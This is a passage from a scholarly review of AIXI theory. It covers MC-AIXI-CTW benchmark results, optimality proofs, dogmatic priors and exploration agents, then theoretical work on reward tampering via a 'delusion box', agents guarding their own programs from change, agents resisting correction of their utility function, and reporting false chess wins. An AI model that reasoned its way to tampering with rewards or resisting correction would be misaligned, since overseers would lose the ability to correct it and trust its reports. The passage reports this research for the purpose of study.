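Veness and colleagues also replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that builds no tree. It tries each first action many times, follows it with random actions up to the horizon, and picks the first action with the highest average return. Both planners used the same learned model and the same number of simulations.

| Problem | Average reward with ρUCT | With the simpler planner | Best possible average |
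|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | – |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | about 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | – |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 0.59 | below 0.67 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

Veness and colleagues state the optimum for Kuhn poker, and the other values in the last column follow from the rules if each game restarts at random. In the 4 × 4 grid, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the bottom right corner and then lands at random in one of the other 15 cells. It cannot tell which, so its best strategy is to alternate between moving right and down. Reaching the corner once from each of the 15 cells then takes 62 steps in total, which gives an average reward of 15/62 per step. In noughts and crosses, a win earns a reward of 2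 and takes at least three moves, so the average cannot exceed 2/3. The Tiger score is slightly above the optimum because chance still affects an average over 5,000 cycles. The description of the rules doesn't determine an optimum for the two remaining problems, because it omits where the mouse restarts and the penalty for standing up. Veness and colleagues report that the agent came close to the optimum there too.

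The search tree made a clear difference in only two problems. In Tiger, looking ahead is almost unnecessary. After one sound, the agent is 85% sure of the tiger's position, and opening the other door has an expected reward of −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. After two sounds that agree, it is 97% sure, and the expected reward is about 6.7. In both cases, the better action is the one with the higher immediate reward. In Extended Tiger, the agent has to stand up before it can collect anything, and standing up is useful only if the agent then opens the right door. The simpler planner follows standing up with random actions, which usually end badly. Its score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per cycle that an agent would get by listening forever.

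The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, which takes three cycles on average, and then play paper. Scissors breaks even against a random opponent, so the agent gains an average of one point every four cycles. Playing scissors helps only on the next move, so a planner has to look at least two steps ahead to find this strategy.

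Veness and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the agent, with a single context tree, on the same game in their shorter 2010 paper. That version reached the optimum within a million cycles, while Active-LZ's published results were still below the optimum after 100 million.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a two-player game played with a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one card. The opponent either passes or bets another chip, and then the agent does the same. If the opponent bets and the agent passes, the opponent wins the pot. If the opponent passes and the agent bets, the opponent must either match the bet or give up the pot. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins. The agent observes its own card and the opponent's action, which gives six possible situations.

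The opponent plays a Nash strategy, which the other player cannot exploit by changing its behaviour. Against it, the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average. The agent's score of 0.06 is consistent with this maximum. In the 2010 paper, Veness and colleagues considered this their most impressive result, because the agent was given neither the rules nor the opponent's strategy.

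The task is easier than equilibrium play, though. In four of the six situations, the right action is common sense, such as betting with the king or passing with the jack after the opponent bets. Whether to match a bet with the queen and whether to bluff with the jack are the difficult decisions. A Nash opponent bets and passes in proportions that make both actions equally good in these two situations, so the agent can choose either without losing anything. It therefore only had to learn a best response to one fixed opponent. An adaptive opponent, however, could exploit an agent that always bluffed or never did.

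The game took five million cycles, far more than any other problem, probably because the advantage from good play is small compared with the luck in each round. The agent wins or loses at least one chip every round, while good play earns an average of 1/18 of a chip. Even over 5,000 test rounds, the average score has a standard error of at least 0.014, which is too large to reliably distinguish a score of 0.06 from one of 0.04.

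### Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man test, the agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze, eats food pellets and avoids four ghosts. It has no map and receives 16 observation bits, which show the adjacent walls (4 bits), the directions in which it can see a ghost (4), the directions in which it can see food (4), whether it can smell food within two, three or four steps (3), and whether a power pill is active (1). The agent loses 1 point for a move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gains 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, so planning would be difficult even with a complete description of the rules.

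The agent's average reward rose with experience and with the number of simulations per decision. Veness and colleagues watched it play and concluded that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which is good strategy in the original game. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. This may be because its context covers fewer than four cycles and its search looks only four steps ahead. When the nearest pellet is farther away than that, no simulated future includes the reward for eating it.

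### How much the results depend on AIXI

Veness and colleagues wanted to find out whether AIXI's theory could lead to a practical algorithm, and their experiments show that it can. The agent uses AIXI's formula with a smaller mixture, and the same program learned to play eight different games at or near the optimal level. The theory predicts this result for environments in which a short stretch of recent history contains most of the useful information.

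The experiments provide much less evidence about what distinguishes AIXI from other learning agents. The mixture contains no general programs, so the results don't test Solomonoff's prior. No experiment replaced the preference for small trees with a different prior, so the results also don't show how much that preference contributes. The agent relied on random actions for much of the exploration that AIXI would do by planning. Veness and colleagues list this as one of the agent's two main limitations, along with its restricted model class, because a full Bayesian treatment of exploration is computationally intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically short.

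The simpler planner's scores suggest that the learned model mattered more than the search on most of these problems. Veness and colleagues attribute this to the modest problems they chose. In 2026, Kim and Lee reported that their CTW-based agent had an advantage over MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the same problems when computing time was limited.

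## Results that narrowed the optimality claims, 2010 to 2021

As of 2008, AIXI was known to be balanced Pareto optimal, but this followed directly from its definition, and the self-optimising theorem did not cover the class of all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that AIXI still met a more lenient standard, which requires an agent only to do well eventually, from wherever its past actions have left it. Work published from 2010 onwards refuted the conjecture, and by 2015 had shown that AIXI's other optimality claims were either trivial or dependent on the reference machine.

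### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

The standard has two versions, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let hₜ be the history before cycle t. V*_μ(hₜ) is the best value attainable in environment μ from that point on, and V_μ(π, hₜ) is the value of policy π from the same point. Both are discounted sums of future rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment μ of the class,

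V*_μ(hₜ) − V_μ(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall goes to zero:

(1/n) Σ_{t=1…n} [ V*_μ(hₜ) − V_μ(π, hₜ) ] → 0 as n → ∞

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of cycles it spends on them shrinks to zero. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another never pays. An agent that picks the bad machine only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first million cycles. It is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal, because the mistakes never stop.

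Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, so the HeavenHell pair no longer rules them out. After the wrong first action the agent gets no reward, but neither would any other policy, so the shortfall is zero. An agent that has permanently lost any chance of reward therefore counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter thought this flaw was probably unavoidable for learning agents in environments with irreversible mistakes.

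### AIXI stops exploring

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to every fixed prior. Orseau published a further paper in 2013. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring, which refuted Hutter's conjecture. They found this surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and exploitation correctly.

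*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how exploration ends. A safe action always pays 0.5. A gamble pays 0 before some unknown cycle i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the gamble never paying, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting cycle i = 0, 1, 2, …. Its discount factor is 0.9.

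In cycle 0, the gamble succeeds with probability ¼. Trying it once and then keeping to the better action is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying, so the agent explores. If a trial fails in cycle 100, the probability that the gamble never succeeds rises to 102/103, and another trial is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. The agent never gambles again, because the safe action gives it no information that could change its decision. By the same calculation, any failure from cycle 8 onwards is the last, so the agent can fail at most nine times. If the gamble starts to succeed only after the last attempt, the agent receives 0.5 per cycle forever while 1 is available. It is then neither strongly nor weakly optimal, although its forecast of its own rewards is perfectly accurate.

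### What any agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter studied whether another agent could succeed where AIXI failed. They found that, for any computable discount function, no single deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

Their proof begins with an environment in which the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". Another computable environment is identical up to that time, but in it a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this because it no longer plays runs that long. With a discount factor of 0.99, the run needs only 28 unrewarded cycles. Playing it is worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75, while the agent's own policy is worth at most 0.5. Kim and Lee restate the result as a lower limit, showing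 that for every deterministic policy, including AIXI, there is an environment in which the shortfall never settles below ¼.

Weak optimality is possible under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent picks the first environment that fits its history from a list of all deterministic computable environments, and acts optimally for it. In cycle t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. Its first million cycles include about 14 bursts, which take up around a hundred cycles in total. The bursts have to grow longer because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of unrewarded actions.

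This guarantee has no useful time limit. Suppose that finding a better policy takes one particular sequence of 29 actions, with two choices at each step. A random burst long enough to contain the sequence has about a 1 in 540 million chance of producing it. Since the number of bursts grows only like the logarithm of the agent's age, the agent would typically need about e^(540,000,000) cycles. The agent is also uncomputable, as is any deterministic policy with this guarantee. If such a policy were computable, an environment could use its program against it, as in the proof for AIXI.

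Weak optimality also depends on the discount function. No deterministic policy is even weakly optimal with weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which are almost the same as the 1/k² that Hutter had found appealing. At cycle t, half of the remaining weight lies between cycles t and 2t. An agent can miss a reward that only a run of t unrewarded actions would unlock, but if it keeps making such runs, each one lowers its average value by a fixed amount.

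### An environment that punishes the test

In the example with S and R, a sufficiently long horizon always persuaded the agent to try the risky action R. This is no longer true with a third environment, in which S pays 0.5 until the agent first uses R, after which every action pays zero forever. Let this environment have weight h, while environments 1 and 2 share the rest in the same ratio of four to one. With m steps left, trying R is worth

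(1 − h) · (0.6m − 0.4)

and always playing S is worth 0.5m.

| Weight h of environment 3 | The agent tries R only if it has |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 4 steps left |
| 0.10 | more than 9 steps left |
| 0.15 | more than 34 steps left |
| 0.16 | more than 84 steps left |
| 1/6 or more | never tries R |

At h = 1/6, environments 2 and 3 have equal weight. R gains half a point per cycle in environment 2 and loses half a point per cycle in environment 3, so the two cancel out over a long life. The small loss from a failed test in environment 1 then makes S the better choice at any horizon. Postponing the test doesn't help. S gives a reward of 0.5 in all three environments, so playing it never changes their weights, and the agent has the same reason to avoid R after a million cycles as it had at the start. If environment 2 is the real one, the agent forgoes half the attainable reward forever.

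An agent that really faced a one-in-six risk of ruin would be right to avoid R. But AIXI's weights depend on the reference machine, and a designer can pick a machine on which the program for environment 3 is short.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a suitable choice of machine can make AIXI afraid of every departure from a given policy. Take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Then form the new mixture

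ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

for a small number ε. This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. Leike and Hutter gave such a prior the name "dogmatic".

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change the weight of ν from 1/(1 + ε). If ν is true, deviating from π brings no reward, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). The value of following π is whatever ξ predicts for it. The agent therefore follows π after every history in which that prediction is above ε. With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 99%, and AIXI follows any policy from which it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward.

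The policy π can be very poor. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is ⅓, so AIXI with this prior does worse than an agent that guesses at random. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing any slot machine with a positive expected payout.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" under which all policies have the same value. Every program for the universal Turing machine that defines this prior begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's m actions before the environment receives them. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so in the mixture the agent's actions do not affect its percepts, and the tie-breaking rule determines all its actions.

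A change of machine can do only limited harm to prediction, but there is no such limit for AIXI, because the change can alter its behaviour permanently. Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting. A discounting agent cannot wait long before it starts to collect reward, so it relies on its prior while it still knows little, and then explores too little to correct the prior's biases. They point out two exceptions. With a horizon of a single cycle, AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction, because threats about later rewards cannot influence it. The other exception is ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon, which Hutter's self-optimising theorem already covered.

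### Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence

In the same paper, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. Any rival that does better than a policy π in some environment must act differently from π after some history. They construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so π is still Pareto optimal. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one of π's actions. Pareto optimality therefore cannot distinguish AIXI from a policy of never doing anything.

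Balanced Pareto optimality excludes some policies, but it depends on the prior weights. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a policy has this property exactly when it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. AIXI scores highest only if the intelligence measure and the agent use the same reference machine. If the agent has a dogmatic prior for a bad policy, its score on the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

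Instead of rigging the agent, one can rig the measure by choosing the mixture of environments it uses to score policies. Let ν be an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A mixture with 99.9% of its weight on ν gives AIXI a score of at most 0.001, and gives every policy that starts differently at least 0.999. By a similar construction, a policy of doing nothing can score within any chosen margin of the maximum.

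Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the machine. They still thought that AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only as a theory relative to the chosen machine. Their proofs show that bad machines exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone would choose one by accident.

### Would a natural machine or early training be enough?

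AIXI can be defended on the grounds that the machines in these proofs are contrived and a natural one would give it sensible priors, but this defence needs a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter agreed that their machines should count as unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how likely they are to simulate one another given the lengths of the programs this takes. He found that no such distribution exists.

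Another proposal is to admit only machines that can simulate some ordinary machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. This doesn't settle which machine is ordinary, and it can still admit machines that produce dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, the machine behind a dogmatic prior can simulate the original machine with only 7 extra bits. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the original machine needs a program roughly as long as a description of the original machine, the policy π and ε. That description may be short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

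Another defence is that enough early data would correct a bad prior. This works only if the data include the actions the agent avoids, so no amount of data from playing S alone would help. In the three-environment example, a trainer could force the agent to use R once. If R gives a reward of 1, environment 2 is the real one. If R gives 0 and S still gives 0.5 afterwards, environment 3 is ruled out. But if environment 3 is real, forcing the agent to use R causes the disaster.

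Training that includes deviations can still fail under a different prior, one that puts most of its weight on an environment that punishes deviations only after training ends. Participants in a LessWrong forum discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, raised the same difficulty about training, and one granted that there was a loosely bounded set of "good" universal priors. That seems fair, and the defence is persuasive for priors that people would actually consider, but the judgement that a prior is reasonable has to come from outside the theory.

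Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior might be harmful even with a natural choice of universal machine. Some short programs describe simple universes with enough computation for intelligent beings to evolve. If those beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using the prior for important decisions, they could make part of their universe reproduce that person's data so far, followed by false predictions that served their own ends. A program that runs their universe and reads off that part might be shorter than one that describes the real source of the data, and so have more weight. One reply is that the bound on Solomonoff's total prediction error still holds, so such programs lose their weight after enough wrong predictions. However, the bound doesn't limit the damage from each error, and a single false prediction at the right moment could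 lead an agent into an irreversible mistake. Another reply is that the beings would have to guess which machine and data the predictor used. Whether the danger is real depends on program lengths that nobody can compute.

### Agents that keep exploring

Other researchers changed the agent rather than the prior. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, requires only a small change. The version that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analysed in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* repeats three steps:

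1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until the planning horizon has passed.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

In the three-environment example with h = 1/6, each draw has a 1/6 chance of picking environment 2, in which case the agent plays R. It takes six draws on average to pick environment 2. The table compares the agent's eventual reward per cycle with that of AIXI, which always plays S.

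| Real environment | AIXI | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1: R always pays 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2: R always pays 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3: R ends all reward | 0.5 | 0 |

Thompson sampling counts as asymptotically optimal both in environment 2, where it finds the better action, and in environment 3, where it ruins itself with probability one.

Leike and colleagues proved that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is not strongly optimal, because it occasionally draws a false environment and acts on it for a whole planning period without benefit. They left open whether it is weakly optimal, but Cohen and colleagues later described it that way.

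They also proved that if the agent can always recover most of the value after a mistake, and its horizon grows more slowly than its age, then the average reward it loses per cycle compared with the best policy goes to zero. A discount weight of e^(−√t)/√t meets the horizon condition, because its horizon grows like √t.

Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even where nothing is dangerous. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one slot machine pays 1 − ε, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps to the machine that pays 0.999 and loses 0.1 over 100 cycles compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 to gain an extra 0.001 per cycle afterward.

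BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, explores to gain information. It normally acts like AIXI, but when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it takes a burst of actions chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible. The threshold falls over time. If the prior's uncertainty is finite, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rare. It is then weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

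Strong optimality remained an open problem until *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented an agent named Inq. Inq considers exploratory plans of every length m. In each cycle it takes the next step of a given plan with a probability proportional to the information it expects from that plan, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). The impossibility result of 2011 does not apply to Inq because it acts at random. A random agent can explore with a probability that shrinks towards zero, such as 1/t in cycle t, and still explore infinitely often, whereas a deterministic agent either explores at a given moment or doesn't. Inq's value approaches the best attainable in every computable environment, including random ones, provided that the distance it looks ahead does not keep growing over time.

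Like the weakly optimal agent of 2011, Inq can be extremely slow. It decides again in every cycle whether to continue a plan, and for a ten-step plan the probability of continuing is at most 1/1,100 per cycle. The chance of completing the plan in one attempt is therefore below 10⁻³⁰, unless Inq's other choices happen to coincide with it.

### The cost of trying everything

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan, of every length, infinitely often if it has infinitely many opportunities to do so. This is a more serious problem than slowness. Suppose an agent has infinitely many opportunities to carry out some plan but does so only finitely many times. Then some computable environment has given exactly the same percepts so far, but would give the maximum reward forever if the agent carried out the plan once more. The agent never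 finds out, so it is not strongly optimal in that environment.

Some of those plans may destroy the agent. If a plan has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It can escape eventual destruction only if opportunities to carry out such a plan stop arising. Under the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent, with probability one. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can no longer do anything dangerous to itself has lost most of its abilities.

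The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to receive nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. The same result holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even without this assumption. The result for weakly optimal agents in general is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the fraction of cycles in which the agent has the opportunity tends to zero.

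The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. The reply was that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so the recommendation alone barely constrains how much an agent explores.

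Cohen and colleagues proposed leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, normally maximises expected reward but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. If its horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's actual policy, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it collected more reward than both the asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor. But it is only guaranteed to match the mentor. In the three-environment example with h = 1/6, if the mentor never plays R, Mentee has no reason to try it and collects 0.5 per cycle forever, even if R would yield 1.

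## Reward, self-modification and death, 2011 to 2025

AIXI's definition separates the agent from its environment, so rewards arrive exactly as the environment sends them and the agent cannot change its own program. A real machine lacks this separation, because its reward travels along a wire or sits in memory, its program runs on hardware it may be able to reach, and someone can switch it off. From 2011, several researchers kept AIXI's way of planning and worked out what the agent would do if its actions could affect its reward signal, its program or its survival.

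### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and an ordinary "inner" environment. Every observation, including the reward, passes through the box before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions contains a program for the box and a normal action for the inner environment. The box initially changes nothing, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1. According to the LessWrong entry *Delusion Box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

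Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan like AIXI but have different utility functions. A utility function assigns a score to each history, and for AIXI this score is the latest reward.

| Agent | What raises its score | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A higher reward | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Yes, to display those observations |
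| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting the next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many environments as possible | Not consistently, since its own program's output teaches it little |

Let p be the probability the reward-seeking agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be its average reward if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per cycle. Not using it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time p passes 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 67% for an agent that earns 0.5 per cycle without the box and 91% for one that earns 0.9.

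The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because its score halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display the right observations in three, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent can learn that the box exists more easily than it can learn the complicated world. Once it is fairly sure the box exists, it can stop making prediction errors by using the box to replace its observations with simple ones.

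The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the inner environment. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only the reward and still receives everything else, so it can still plan fully.

Orseau proposed the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an agent that needs no teacher, and proved it strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Ring and Orseau concluded that it might be the best basis for a general AI. The agent behaves as designed, but its design gives it no task that people want done and no reason to avoid a destructive experiment if the result would be informative.

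Ring and Orseau argued most of this informally rather than proving it. They also assumed that the agent had explored enough to be confident that the box existed, which AIXI might never do, since it can stop exploring early. More careful reasoning would not keep an agent from using the box, because the box does increase the reward the agent receives. Ring and Orseau point out that even a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, would use it.

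In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed an agent that learns a model of the environment from its history and applies its utility function to the state of the modelled world rather than to its observations. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying its own observations, provided that its model includes the tampering. However, the designer has to define the utility function in terms of a model that the agent has yet to learn, which is much harder than sending a reward.

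### Programs that the agent or the world can rewrite

In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring allowed the agent to change its own program. One of their test cases was the Simpleton Gambit, which Heinisch calls a Faustian deal in *Universal agents and utility functions*. The agent is offered the maximum utility forever if it becomes a "simpleton" that takes the same action in every cycle. An agent that counts only future rewards has every reason to accept, because it will still receive the maximum after the change.

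Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to read and overwrite the agent's program too. In each cycle, the agent proposes the next version of its program, and the environment returns an observation together with the program that will actually run next. The agent can now lose the ability to pursue its goal, which Ring and Orseau call mortality. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 in each cycle when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

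In one simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The only possible replacement for its program is a simpleton that sets the delusion box to a reward of 0. While the original program is intact, it sets the box to 1. The agent's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, which gives it the same utility function as the survival agent. Since it already has the highest reward it can get, it only has to plan how to prevent anyone from changing its program.

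This equivalence depends on the reward that follows the replacement. The agent willingly gives up its program in the Simpleton Gambit, where the replacement keeps receiving the maximum reward, but protects it in the survival case, where the replacement receives none. The strict argument covers only an agent that knows its environment, although Ring and Orseau expected learning agents to eventually behave similarly.

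The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma. It has to observe the world to avoid threats to its program, but observing a complicated world leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because it has to choose its actions intelligently to keep learning. It doesn't become a mere survival agent, because it can't learn just by staying intact.

### Three ways to value a future with a different goal

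The Simpleton Gambit raises the question of which utility function the agent should use to judge a future in which its utility function has changed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, answered it for agents that can make any change to themselves at any time. Each action now consists of a normal action and a choice of the policy or utility function for the next cycle. The value of an action in cycle t is an expected discounted sum,

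E[ Σ_{k=t…∞} α^(k−t) · u(history up to cycle k) ]

where α is the discount factor. Everitt and colleagues defined three versions of this value, which differ in the utility function u and in the policy that the calculation assumes will choose later actions.

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future cycle with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will stay in control.
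- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function but predicts later actions from the policy that will really be in control.

In an example from the paper, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". Suppose that ten games remain, and that the agent will win eight if it keeps playing properly, scoring 1 for each win. If it enters the command, every future position scores 1 whatever moves it makes, so it has no reason to play well and wins only one game.

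| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of rewriting it | Choice | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites | 1 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent | 8 or 1 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Keeps | 8 |

The ignorant agent expects to win eight games either way, because it does not account for how the command will change its play. Its tie-breaking rule determines whether it enters the command. If entering the command also brought a benefit worth 0.01 of a game, the ignorant agent would enter it and lose seven games as a result.

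Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will change only to policies that are also optimal, by its original utility function, along the course of events that actually occurs. If a new policy did worse after some possible percept, adopting it would have a lower value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its program with a faster one that acts the same way. Hibbard proved a related result in 2011, but he assumed the agent would change itself only for a strict improvement. The later theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

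It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. AIXI cannot know this, because its models of the world cannot contain AIXI. AIXI's formula assumes, as an ignorant agent does, that the same calculation will choose every later action.

The theorem does not rule out tampering with the reward signal either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. If the utility function is "the latest reward", an agent that preserves it still has a reason to use the delusion box. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply the realistic principle to the rule that computes rewards. Their agent judges its plans by the current reward function, so it gains nothing from installing one that gives higher rewards.

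A realistic agent also has a drawback, which is that it resists correction. If its designers want to fix a mistake in its utility function, the agent judges the future after the fix by the faulty function. A commenter on Heinisch's post gave an example in which an agent chooses between A and B twice. The agent's utility is 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB, but it knows that someone will swap the values of AA and AB before its second choice. An ignorant agent picks A, expecting AA, and ends up with AB. A realistic agent predicts that its changed self would follow A with B, so it limits the effect of the change by picking B first, and gets BB.

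Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Thompson sampling and occasional random actions usually lower expected utility, so an agent whose long-run guarantees depend on them would have a reason to delete them.

### Death as missing probability

Being switched off for good needs no addition to AIXI's theory. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall in the semimeasure ξ as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

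L(h a) = 1 − Σ_{e} ξ(e | h a)

If no percept follows the action a, the agent never acts again, because a policy chooses an action only after receiving a percept.

Martin and colleagues proved that the missing probability has the same effect on a reward-maximising agent as a chance of entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0.

Adding a constant to every reward can turn an AIXI agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten cycles left. It can continue and receive 0.4 per cycle, for a total of 4, or end the interaction immediately and receive nothing. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the total for continuing to −6, but ending the interaction still yields 0, so the agent now prefers to end it.

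| | Continue | End the interaction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, between 0 and 1 | 4 | 0 | Continue |
| After subtracting 1, semimeasure | −6 | 0 | End |
| After subtracting 1, explicit death state | −6 | −10 | Continue |

The last row shows why ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem. If death is a state with its own reward, the subtraction lowers that reward too, and the ranking stays the same. With a semimeasure, the value of death stays at 0 while the subtraction lowers the other values. Martin and colleagues proved the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

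They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, without its designers having to define a forbidden level of capability. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous and would need a safe way to end its existence. Its rewards would give it no reason to choose a method that avoided harming others.

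An agent that has to learn its environment also misjudges its chances of survival. For example, an agent might start by giving equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of ending the agent in each cycle. Each cycle it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 20 cycles that environment has a weight of about 11%, so the agent puts its risk of dying in the next cycle at about 1%, even if the true risk is still 10%. Only its own death could correct the estimate, and the agent can't learn from that.

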